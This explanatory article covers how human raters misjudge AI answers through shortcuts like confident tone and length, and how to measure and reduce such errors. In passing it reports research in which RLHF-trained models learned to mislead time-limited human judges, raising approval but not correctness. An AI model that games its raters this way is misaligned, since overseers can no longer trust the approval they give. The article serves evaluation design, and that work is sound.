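# Interface and training measures against raters' misjudgement of AI answers

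## How raters misjudge AI answers and what can be changed

A rater judges the quality or correctness of AI answers for a company or research group. Many raters work online for pay, while others volunteer by voting on public websites. Developers use their verdicts to decide which of two models is better and to shape the next model.

Raters may score an answer, compare two answers or check a single claim. In PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, participants scored each chatbot response from 1 to 100. On the voting site Chatbot Arena, raters pick the better of two answers, and the site uses these votes to rank models. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters took one sentence at a time, searched the web, and marked the sentence as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed or not in need of a source. The researchers then compared each mark with a gold label, a trusted verdict on the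 same sentence. Scores and comparisons are usually holistic ratings, which give one number or preference for the whole answer.

To evaluate models, researchers average such ratings and rank the models by the result. To train a chatbot, a developer typically fits a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would prefer, then adjusts the chatbot until its answers get high predicted scores. Random mistakes by raters do limited harm because they largely cancel out over thousands of ratings, but a shared bias does not cancel out. If raters as a group mistake confidence for correctness, training pushes the chatbot to sound confident and, in the worst case, to mislead the people who rate its answers.

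In an invented example, a parent asks whether an eight-month-old with a cough may have a spoonful of honey. Answer A runs to four tidy paragraphs. It correctly explains how coughs develop and when to see a doctor, but it also states firmly that pasteurised honey is fine because the heat destroys the spores that cause infant botulism, a rare and dangerous illness. Pasteurising does not destroy those spores. Answer B says in two plain sentences that babies should not have honey before their first birthday, pasteurised or not, because it can carry botulism spores. A good many raters would choose Answer A, which is fluent and confident, despite its one decisive error.

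### The shortcuts

A rater who chooses A without checking the claim about spores has judged the answer by an easy cue instead of its content. This is a heuristic misjudgement, which means it comes from a mental shortcut. Seven such shortcuts matter for rating.

| Shortcut | What the rater does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Takes ease of reading for quality of content | Answer A reads like a clinic leaflet, so the rater assumes that somebody checked it |
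| Confident tone | Takes firm wording for truth | "Pasteurised honey is safe" passes; "I think it may be safe" sends the rater to a search engine |
| Length | Takes more text for more knowledge | Four paragraphs beat two sentences |
| Halo effect | Lets an overall impression colour the judgement of separate qualities | The rater likes A's warm manner and marks up its accuracy too |
| Anchoring | Stays too close to a first figure or suggestion | The rater sees that a colleague gave A nine out of ten and settles on eight |
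| Confirmation bias | Favours what fits an existing belief and discounts the rest | The rater grew up on honey for coughs and skims past B's warning |
| Automation bias | Relies too much on the output of an automated system | An AI checker marks A as accurate and the rater agrees without looking |

The halo effect has the longest history. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) gives the usual definition: "the influence of a global evaluation on evaluations of individual attributes". For anchoring, confirmation bias and automation bias, the table follows *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which reports an experiment on people checking AI output, discussed further below.

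In practice the shortcuts overlap. Answer A is long, fluent and confident, and a rater who prefers it could not say which of these cues caused the preference. To find out, a researcher has to vary one cue and hold the others constant.

### How far surface cues move ratings

The best-known measurement of how tone affects raters is from 2023, which is old for this field. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo placed a hidden instruction before each request so that the same models answered in an authoritative, hesitant or ordinary voice. Crowdworkers, who were told to consult Wikipedia or Google, marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers marked 300 of the answers themselves as a reference. Excluding refusals, the shares of answers marked as containing a factual error were as follows.

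| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the answers became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the crowdworkers reported fewer. However, the people who made the reference labels knew the hypothesis. The sample was also small, with 300 answers spread over five styles, two of which varied the complexity of the language instead. With roughly sixty answers per style, the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% may reflect only two or three answers, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too wide to explain that way. The crowdworkers were also paying attention, since they gave lower marks more than 97% of the time when the researchers inserted an answer to a different question.

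Those mismatched answers also exposed a halo effect. Raters marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, although an answer to the wrong question is irrelevant but no more likely to be false. When a separate group gave overall scores from 1 to 5, a factual error lowered the score far less than a refusal did, so the overall scores concealed factual errors, the fault that matters in the honey case.

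The cleanest experiment on length is in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). People read a model's answer to a quiz question and estimated the probability that it was right. The researchers varied how sure the explanation sounded and how long it was, from about nine words to around a hundred. People gave higher probabilities when the explanation sounded surer or was longer, but neither the extra words nor the reasoning in them helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability with the AUC, the chance that a rater gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements of confidence, with no reliable difference between them. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2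 and GPT-4o) are no longer current, but the experiment studied how readers respond to wording and length.

Larger datasets also link length to higher ratings, though with less control over causes. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people from the PRISM dataset. Among responses to the same prompt, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale, the strongest association among the twelve text features they measured. The corresponding figure for relevance to the prompt was 3.69 points. Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual, while the density of names and figures in an answer was almost unrelated to how factual it seemed. Yet the same participants had earlier rated the importance of factual answers at 89 out of 100. When both answers came from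 the same model, in later turns of the conversation, the association with length fell to 1.84 points, which suggests that part of the larger figure reflects something other than length.

Longer answers are sometimes better, which is the main difficulty in interpreting such numbers. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), about 66% of the advantage that raters gave to higher-quality outputs was associated with length, but those outputs were also longer, so it is unclear how much of the 66% is bias. Only studies that vary length while holding correctness constant, like that of Steyvers and colleagues, avoid this problem.

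References are another such cue. *Search Arena* (2025) reports that, on a site where visitors vote between answers from models with web search, citations raised an answer's chances of winning whether they supported the claim beside them (weight 0.29) or were irrelevant (0.27). The small group of evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) was also more satisfied with answers that had more references, regardless of the references' credibility.

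Two other datasets qualify this. Voters on *SciArena* (2025), a platform for questions about the scientific literature, clearly preferred citations that matched the claims, and they gave length less than half the weight that voters in *Search Arena* did (0.141 against 0.33). *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) likewise reports that human judges favoured varied citations over numerous ones and marked down answers whose citations did not match the reference list, although length still changed the win rate by an estimated 21.4%. So raters can look past the number of references, at least for some questions. It is unclear from these comparisons whether the difference comes from the voters' expertise or the kind of question.

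Some cues that affect ratings lie outside the answer. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six models after seeing a landing page that described the model accurately, oversold it or undersold it. Before using the model, the oversold group rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 and the undersold group at 4.79. After three tasks the gap was smaller but still present. The quality of the finished work depended on the actual model, not the description. Work quality did not significantly predict how people's impressions changed (standardised coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11 on two scales), whereas the feeling that the model had met expectations predicted the change well (0.47 and 0.50).

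That last contrast should carry somewhat less weight. "Met my expectations" and "my impression improved" describe much the same feeling in the same person, so a strong correlation is unsurprising. GPT-5 graded the finished work, and its grades agreed only loosely with those of human raters, who agreed just as loosely with one another. Such noise hides real relationships. The participants also judged a model after a whole session, while a rater usually judges one answer. There is firmer evidence that a label alone shifted the ratings and that about half an hour of direct experience did not fully undo the shift.

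### Shortcut or missing knowledge

Raters can misjudge an answer because they lack knowledge as well as because they take a shortcut. The rater of the honey answers, for example, may not know what pasteurising does to spores. The two kinds of error look identical in the data but need different remedies.

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) come close to isolating the shortcut. They showed 505 people news comments, half of which contained a logical fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. Spotting a fallacy takes no outside knowledge. Each participant saw either a label naming the comments' supposed author or no label. People rated the fallacious comments at about 3.4 out of 5 for logical accuracy when the label was "written by human" or "human with AI assistance", and at 2.4 to 2.6 with any other label or none. Sound comments scored about the same under every label.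 The people who accepted the bad arguments were able to see the flaws, as their counterparts did when the same arguments were labelled differently. Those who accepted them also spent about three minutes less on the task.

The experiment by Beck and colleagues shows the other failure. Their 2,784 participants checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had planted several types of error in the figures. Participants caught 82% of the garbled numbers and about 77% of the numbers taken from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke a rule for what counts as a valid figure, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, but it was only 75 pence, so this is weak evidence about motivation. Still, participants who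 caught most of the garbled numbers were plainly reading the figures, and most of them did not grasp the rule.

The two failures often make each other worse. Participants in the quiz study by Steyvers and colleagues mostly knew nothing about the subjects. They agreed with the model on 82% of the multiple-choice questions. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's own answer would have been right in 39% of those cases. Readers who don't know the subject can judge an answer only by its tone and length, so telling them to ignore both leaves them with nothing to judge by.

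A designer can tell these cases apart with a small trial, by rewriting answer A in a hesitant voice, keeping the false claim, and showing the two versions to different raters. If many more raters catch the error in the hesitant version, the confident tone was keeping them from making a check they were able to make. If hardly any raters catch it in either version, the designer needs to give them the fact about spores, through an on-screen source or training, or find other raters for the task.

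### Three places to intervene

To reduce these errors, a designer can change the form raters fill in, the material they see, or the skills they have.

Two of the five measures change the rating form. With a decomposed rubric, the rater judges each criterion separately instead of giving a single overall score, and a stated rule combines the results. Accuracy has its own score, so answer A's politeness cannot make up for its claim about spores. Required error-finding makes the rater search for faults before giving any score, for instance by highlighting the exact words that are wrong. There is some evidence that the form matters. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores followed specific errors more closely when raters had first gone through a list of error types. Forms can also do harm. When Beck and colleagues required anyone who rejected a figure to type in the correct one, participants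 accepted more wrong figures and rejected fewer right ones, as one would expect when rejecting a figure takes extra work.

Designers can also give raters an evidence panel or a critique. An evidence panel shows sources or quotations that bear on the answer; for the honey question, it might show a health agency's page on infant botulism. A critique is a written statement of what is wrong with the answer, now usually written by another AI model, and could point to the sentence on pasteurising. Both supply knowledge that the rater lacks, but a critique also introduces automation bias, since a rater can follow a mistaken critique as easily as a mistaken answer. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the model's name from raters, which takes almost no effort, although raters may still recognise a model by its style.

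The fifth measure is to train raters by having them practise on answers with known faults, telling them what they missed, and checking whether they are right as often as they think. Raters differ enough to make this worth trying. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people who were sceptical of AI and automation were more accurate than enthusiasts, mainly because they let fewer errors pass. But they also rejected more correct figures, and a course that only makes raters suspicious would lead them to mark down answer B as well. A course also cannot supply every fact. A well-trained rater who has never heard of heat-resistant spores will at best notice that answer A depends entirely on one sentence about pasteurising, and look it up.

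## Measuring rater error before changing the procedure

Before choosing among these measures, a designer needs to know how often the current raters are wrong, and whether they mostly let bad answers through or mostly reject good ones. To find out, the designer has them judge a test set of answers under their usual conditions, with the same screen, time limit and pay, and compares their judgements with gold labels.

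### A test set with known errors

The surest way to get a flawed answer is to plant an error in a sound one. For example, the designer can change "pasteurised or not" in answer B to "unless it is pasteurised" and keep both versions. This adds one sound and one flawed answer to the set, with little room to dispute which is which.

Planted errors may not resemble the mistakes that models make on their own. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting something false. A set of only inserted falsehoods would not have exposed this weakness. For the honey question, an answer with an omission could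 explain botulism at length but leave out the age limit. But Litvak did not count false alarms, so a tool that flagged almost everything would have scored very well.

One remedy is to use natural errors as well as planted ones. *To Err Is Human* (2025) uses both to test an AI tool that looks for mistakes in research papers. The researchers planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers to see how many the tool would find. They also checked everything it flagged in 60 published papers to see how many of the flags were real mistakes. This second check could not reveal the natural errors that the tool had missed.

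A planted error is a fair test of attention only if raters can catch it from the material they are given. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted 34 wrong AI scores for twelve experts, then dropped 8 because the experts' consensus was unclear or because spotting the error took outside knowledge. A designer who suspects that raters lack knowledge should keep the items that require outside knowledge but count them separately.

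### Why agreement cannot replace gold labels

Gold labels are expensive, so it is tempting to measure how often raters agree with one another instead. The simplest figure, the share of answers on which two raters give the same verdict, is easy to misread. Two raters who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement statistics, warns that raw agreement can overstate reliability and points to measures that correct for chance. One of these is Cohen's kappa:

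κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two random raters, observed and chance agreement are both 0.82, so κ is 0. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for a shared bias. If two raters both judge by tone, they will pass every confident answer, flag every hesitant one and reach a κ of 1, and both will accept answer A. Experts can also all agree and be wrong. One of the teaching videos that Dong and colleagues showed their experts placed DNA replication in prophase I of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but replication happens before the division starts. All twelve experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented on lacking the knowledge to judge it.

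An AI assistant makes agreement still less informative, because it gives all the raters the same suggestions. Beck and colleagues point out that studies of AI-suggested labels often measure quality by agreement, and that this may overstate quality for the same reason. When the experts in *EduPanel* saw the AI's scores and comments, their agreement rose from 0.38 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure. Dong and colleagues treat the rise as independent evidence that the AI helped experts reach more consistent judgements. It did make them more consistent, but twelve people reading the same commentary would probably agree more even if the commentary were wrong.

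The same caution applies to comparing one AI judge with another. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two leading models from different companies gave the same label to 67 of 90 items, a κ of 0.60, while the human raters had a κ of only 0.17 among themselves. A team that had compared only the two models would have thought its judge fairly reliable. The human raters agreed too little to provide a settled verdict, so the results do not show that the people were right and the models wrong. The paper recommends fewer labels, with criteria that raters can check, and a minimum level of human agreement before anyone scores a judge against the labels. High agreement does not establish accuracy, but low agreement is a useful warning that the instructions are unclear.

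### When the gold labels are wrong

Gold labels come from people, who can make the same mistakes as the raters. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians label 19,000 AI answers. For most questions, two physicians judged independently, another was added if they did not reach a majority, and anyone who lacked the expertise could abstain. Despite this careful procedure, the average κ between pairs of physicians was only 0.61. The physicians also saw a reference answer taken from a set of student flashcards, so a mistake on a flashcard could have influenced several of them.

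As with ordinary ratings, shared mistakes do more damage than random ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are flawed, but confident wording leads the experts who set the labels to mark 30 of those as sound. A perfect rater, who flags all 100, appears to have made 30 false alarms, while a rater misled by the same wording flags only the other 70 and gets a perfect score.

The choice of gold label can also change how much a measure seems to help. In *EduPanel*, one researcher set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments. Measured against these scores, the experts' average error on the five-point scale fell by 0.14 after they saw the AI's output, compared with 0.05 to 0.10 when the reference scores used only the experts' own blind ratings. People who set gold labels should therefore work without the assistant's output, preferably without a time limit, and note the source for each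 verdict. That source is worth rechecking when several careful raters dispute a label.

Some projects have a more expert team label a sample, then score the ordinary raters against those labels. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports average accuracy of 91% on 210 such items. That is good evidence that the raters applied the guidelines as the experts did, but if the guidelines reward polish, both groups will reward it.

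### Pairs that differ only in a surface cue

Answer A and its hesitant rewrite from the previous section differ only in tone. Both are false, so comparing them cannot show how tone affects ratings of true answers. A more informative design varies tone and correctness independently, which gives four versions of the honey answer: false and confident, false and hesitant, true and confident, and true and hesitant. If a confident tone increases acceptance of the true and false versions by about the same amount, it has made raters more lenient. If it mainly increases acceptance of the false version, it has made them worse at telling the two apart.

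Each rater should see only one version of an answer, since anyone who sees two will notice what has changed. Steyvers and colleagues tested nine combinations of tone and length. They showed each participant a given question only once, and each question appeared about equally often in each combination.

The order of answers on the screen also matters. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three volunteers chose between 30 pairs of answers with equivalent content, one with headings and bullet points and the other in plain prose. One volunteer picked "Response 1" all 30 times. If the formatted version had always come first, this would have looked like a strong preference for formatting. The other two agreed on 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance, while four of five AI judges almost always preferred the formatted version. Two people are far too few to show that formatting doesn't affect humans,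 but the example shows why a designer should randomise positions and not assume that a cue that sways a model also sways raters.

### Counting false acceptances and false rejections separately

With a test set in place, each verdict falls into one of four groups.

| | Rater flags it | Rater passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answer | Hit | False acceptance |
| Sound answer | False rejection, or false alarm | Correct pass |

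Studies use different names for these errors. Beck and colleagues write of undercorrection and overcorrection, and Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, use "false positive" to mean a false acceptance. They trained small language models on a reward meant to imitate human approval, then had people judge the outputs under a time limit. On questions about long passages, with a reward model built for that task, approval rose by six percentage points while correctness hardly changed, so the approval rate alone would have made the training look successful. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% after.

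### Sensitivity and criterion

Procedures are harder to compare on two error rates than on one number, because a new procedure often lowers one rate and raises the other. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal among noise, converts the two rates into sensitivity and a criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the rater tells flawed answers from sound ones. The criterion, written c, is how much suspicion the rater needs before flagging an answer.

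d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1.28 for 10%. In the model behind these formulas, every answer arouses some suspicion in the rater. Flawed answers arouse more on average, and d′ is the distance between the two averages. The rater flags any answer whose suspicion exceeds a threshold, and c is how far that threshold lies above the midpoint between the averages. A rater with a positive c is reluctant to flag answers. The formulas assume that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of answer, which is only approximately true.

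Suppose raters flag 55% of flawed answers and 10% of sound ones. Then z(0.55) is 0.13 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.41 and c is about 0.58. The designer then adds an on-screen warning that AI answers often contain errors and that raters should be suspicious. With the warning, raters flag 75% of flawed answers and 25% of sound ones.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
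| Flawed answers flagged | 55% | 75% |
| Sound answers flagged | 10% | 25% |
| d′ | 1.41 | 1.35 |
| c | 0.58 | 0 |
| Accuracy if half the answers are flawed | 72.5% | 75% |
| Accuracy if a tenth are flawed | 86.5% | 75% |

The warning has made raters stricter but no better at telling flawed answers from sound ones, so d′ has not risen. It appears very effective if the designer looks only at flawed answers, and it even improves overall accuracy when half the test set is flawed. In ordinary work, with one flawed answer in ten, accuracy falls by more than eleven points. With these figures, the warning raises accuracy only if more than about 43% of the answers are flawed. A measure that raised the hit rate to 75% and left false alarms at 10% would bring d′ to about 1.96 and improve accuracy at any share of flawed answers.

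A designer sometimes wants stricter raters. If 100 of 1,000 answers are flawed, raters who see the warning catch 20 more of the flawed answers but also reject 135 more of the sound ones. That is worthwhile if accepting a flawed answer does more than about seven times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, which is plausible for advice on infant botulism but unlikely for film recommendations.

Researchers on misinformation had the same problem with Bad News, a browser game that teaches players manipulative techniques by having them spread false stories. Early evaluations were encouraging because players rated fake headlines as less reliable after the game. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, describe a re-analysis by two of them that separated discernment from strictness. In all but two cases, players had become more sceptical of headlines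 in general and no better at telling true from false. In one exception, the true headlines were so well known that people rated them near the top of the scale before the game. In the other, people judged different headlines before and after the game, so the later ones may have been easier.

Seabrooke and colleagues then ran the latter experiment with 150 people and swapped the two sets of headlines for about half of them. The AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after, and strictness did not change reliably either. With only two true and six false headlines in each test, the experiment could have missed a small effect. A designer who tests raters before and after a change should likewise swap the test sets for about half of the raters.

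Warnings don't always work like the one in the example. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) found that a warning about possible inaccuracies helped people detect false AI content without significantly lowering their belief in genuine content. Training can also raise sensitivity. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts who had practised telling AI-generated images from real ones gained 0.36 in d′, and their criterion shifted by a statistically insignificant 0.12 towards calling images fake. It was important to check both d′ and the criterion because the training showed analysts 50 fakes and only 7 real images, which could easily have taught them to call everything fake.

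On a short test, a rater may catch every flawed answer, giving a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. A common correction, which *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) also applies, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of flawed answers. Twenty hits out of twenty then count as 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%. The correction likewise adds 0.5 to the number of false alarms and 1 to the number of sound answers.

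### How many test answers should be flawed

A test set in which half the answers are flawed measures both kinds of error about equally well, but raters who seem suitably strict on it may be much more lenient in their daily work if flaws are rarer there. People who look for something rare get used to not finding it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed. According to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, earlier experiments consistently attribute such misses mainly to a shift in the criterion (how readily people report a target) and not to lower sensitivity (how well they can tell targets from non-targets). Several also found a stronger shift when people learned after each item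 whether they had been right. Reading an AI answer differs from searching an X-ray image, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

Mixing test answers into the ordinary work, while keeping the share of flawed answers close to usual, avoids most of this problem. Airport software similarly inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells screeners at once when they spot one. But frequent test items also change the work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) added 50 known targets, with feedback, to 250 ordinary searches, which raised the overall share of targets from 10% to 25%. People found more of the ordinary targets without raising more false alarms, but a follow-up experiment suggested that the benefit was largely limited to targets like the planted ones. Raters who often see planted errors in dates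 may likewise get better at checking dates but not at checking anything else.

### Asking for confidence

A yes-or-no verdict does not show whether a rater was guessing or sure. Wen and colleagues asked for the probability that an output was correct, in five steps from 0% to 100%, and counted anything above 50% as acceptance. They could then see that, after training, the model's wrong outputs more often led people to accept them confidently. A designer can also use such a scale to calculate hits and false alarms at several thresholds and combine them into an AUC, as Seabrooke and colleagues did.

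If raters earn a bonus, the payment rule affects what they report. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, a correct verdict earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%, while a wrong one earned $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75%. Answering "unsure" earned $2. A rater who thinks a program is 60% likely to be correct can expect $5.80 from claiming certainty, $3.20 from claiming 75% and $2 from answering "unsure". The researchers deliberately discouraged "unsure" and warn readers not to treat the answers as true probabilities. A proper scoring rule pays raters the most, on average, for reporting what they believe. One such rule pays $1 minus the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. Under this rule, the same rater can expect 76 cents for saying 60% and 60 cents for claiming certainty.

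The form should also have a "don't know" option. The physicians who worked for Philipp and colleagues sensibly abstained more often on questions they found harder. An AI assistant can reduce this caution. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with access to AI advice admitted ignorance less often, even when the advice was wrong and they had a financial incentive to be accurate. In one of its experiments, access to advice raised average confidence by 36 to 46 points out of 100, depending on the stakes. A designer needs a group of raters who work without the assistant to detect this effect.

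### What to compare an assisted procedure with

Any assisted procedure needs to be compared with that group, with the AI alone, and with an imaginary rater who always accepts the AI's answer. The designer should also split the results by whether the assistant was right or wrong. In the following invented example, an assistant judges 100 answers and gives the correct verdict on 80. The figures are numbers of correct verdicts.

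| | Assistant right (80 answers) | Assistant wrong (20 answers) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters without the assistant | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Raters with the assistant | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Assistant alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Rater who always accepts | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Assisted raters score ten points higher than unassisted raters, but they only match the assistant working alone. They do no better because they make two kinds of error. Where the assistant is wrong, they get 8 answers right, compared with 14 without its help, which is over-reliance. Where it is right, they still reject its verdict 8 times, which is under-reliance. Raters who followed the assistant whenever it was right and kept their own judgement whenever it was wrong would get 94 answers right.

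The last two rows are identical because this assistant gives a verdict on every answer. If the screen shows its advice for only some answers, the accepting rater needs a fixed verdict for the rest, such as a pass, and the two scores can differ. An assistant that only writes critiques needs a rule for turning them into verdicts, such as counting any serious objection as a flag.

Leaving out one comparison can reverse a study's conclusion. In the quiz experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who saw GPT-3.5's answers got 51% of the multiple-choice questions right, while the model alone got 52%. With PaLM 2, the figures were 45% and 47%. The experiments had no unassisted group, but the researchers cite an earlier study in which crowdworkers without specialist knowledge scored 35% on similar questions. The assistance seems to help a great deal compared with that figure, but people who had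 it did no better than the model alone.

Unassisted raters should also get as many chances to revise their answers as assisted ones. In *EduPanel*, the experts first scored the videos alone and then reconsidered their scores with the AI's comments in view. Nobody reconsidered their scores without the comments, so part of the improvement may have come from practice or from a second look, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge.

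## What experiments on debiasing people lead one to expect

Psychologists have spent about fifty years trying to reduce errors of judgement, work they call debiasing. The participants in the experiments below tested hypotheses, appraised staff or diagnosed invented patients, and none judged AI answers. Still, the results give a designer who is choosing a measure a rough idea of how much a warning, a thinking exercise or a course can help, and how long the benefit lasts.

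### Warnings and "consider the opposite"

The easiest measure is to tell raters about a bias and ask them to avoid it. In 1982 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff listed four debiasing methods: warning people about a bias, teaching them which way it pushes them, giving them feedback, and coaching them at length (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015, *Debiasing Decisions*). Early results were poor. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) recounts that training reliably improved reasoning on the kind of problem it covered, but often failed on new kinds of problem unless it was as extensive as a statistics course or people knew they were being tested.

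A general warning depends on people noticing the bias in themselves, which Morewedge and colleagues point out they mostly cannot do. Paying people more for accuracy can make their judgements worse, because those who do not know how they err may put extra effort into the wrong correction. A rater who picks answer A in the honey example for its confident tone will usually believe they chose it for its content, and so will see nothing to change when reminded to ignore tone.

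Warnings about one specific mistake can work better than general warnings. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) describes an experiment in which people made better restocking decisions after being warned about a known error in inventory management. This suggests that "check every safety claim against a source" is a better warning than "AI answers often contain errors".

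Another instruction is to consider the opposite. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, attributed several biases to people's failure to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. In two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test an impression of someone's personality, considering the opposite reduced bias more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Considering the opposite is a specific step that people can take even if they already feel perfectly fair, whereas the instruction to be fair gives them no method.

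Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer proposed a more detailed mechanism for anchoring in 2000, in which a first figure brings to mind facts that fit it, while listing reasons why the figure is inappropriate brings to mind facts that don't. Experts who listed such reasons were less influenced by the figure. Fasolo and colleagues cite a similar result for anchoring in staff appraisals, which resemble rating AI answers more closely than most debiasing tasks do.

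A rater who prefers answer A would ask why it might be the worse answer. That question leads fairly directly to the claim about pasteurised honey, because the baby's safety depends on it. The rater would then do a quick search on the claim.

The instruction also has to make raters consider why their own first verdict might be wrong. If a form instead asks everyone why the answer might be wrong, raters may only become stricter, as they did after the on-screen warning in the previous section. Any required error search built on this idea carries that risk.

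### The average effect of training

In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025) found 54 randomised trials, with 10,941 participants, that taught students to resist biases. Their main estimate, from 41 of the trials, is a benefit of g = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). Here g is the difference between the average scores of the trained and untrained groups, divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

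If scores follow a normal curve, a g of 0.26 means that the average trained person does better than about 60% of untrained people, compared with 50% if training had no effect. Suppose that untrained raters miss an average of 40 out of 100 planted errors, with a standard deviation of 15. Training with the average effect would reduce that to about 36, with a confidence interval of about 34 to 38.

Such a small effect is hard to detect. A comparison of trained and untrained raters needs about 230 people in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The debiasing studies that Fasolo and colleagues reviewed averaged 232 participants in total. Among small studies of a small effect, those that reach significance tend to overstate it, and journals are more likely to publish them.

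Swaryandini and colleagues found some risk of publication bias and judged every study to be at unclear or high risk of bias, meaning that its design or reporting leaves room for a distorted result, for instance because too many people dropped out. The true average is therefore more likely to be below 0.26 than above it.

Some errors also resisted training, including the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how typical it looks. Raters make a similar error when they trust an answer because it reads like a clinic leaflet. In *Change my mind* (2025), the University of Queensland's announcement of the results, the researchers say that training on a range of biases helped most because biases often act together. This explanation fits rating, where the shortcuts overlap. However, broader courses may also differ from narrower ones in length or quality.

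### Practice with feedback

Morewedge and colleagues obtained much larger effects in two experiments with about 240 people each. Participants either watched a 30-minute video or played a detective game for about an hour. Both explained three biases and suggested ways to counter them, such as considering alternative explanations. The game also put players in situations that tend to trigger the biases. After each level, players learned how biased their decisions had been, then practised on new problems with immediate feedback.

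The first experiment covered confirmation bias, the bias blind spot (believing one is less biased than others) and the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances. The second covered anchoring, representativeness and the assumption that others think and feel as one does. The table shows how far average bias scores fell from their level before training.

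| | Right after training | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, game | 46% | 35% (8 weeks) |
| Experiment 1, video | 19% | 20% (8 weeks) |
| Experiment 2, game | 32% | 24% (12 weeks) |
| Experiment 2, video | 26% | 19% (12 weeks) |

The researchers suggest that the game did better than the video because it gave people personal feedback and practice. It also took twice as long, so the extra time may explain part of the difference.

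Right after training in the first experiment, people who watched the video scored 69 out of 100 on a test of recognising the biases and telling them apart, while people who played the game scored 59. Yet the players committed the biases less often. A designer who evaluates courses for raters by quizzing them on the content could therefore choose the course that reduces bias less.

Everyone in these experiments received some training, so the improvements include whatever people gain from taking a similar test twice. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes a later study in which people who watched a video unrelated to bias were less biased eight weeks later than right after watching it, though they improved less than people who had played a training game. The before-and-after gains from the games, as large as 1.7 standard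 deviations, are therefore not comparable with the average of 0.26, which comes from comparing trained people with others.

The anchoring result deserves even less weight. Korteling and colleagues dismiss it because answers to the test's questions were too weakly related to one another for the test to measure a single tendency.

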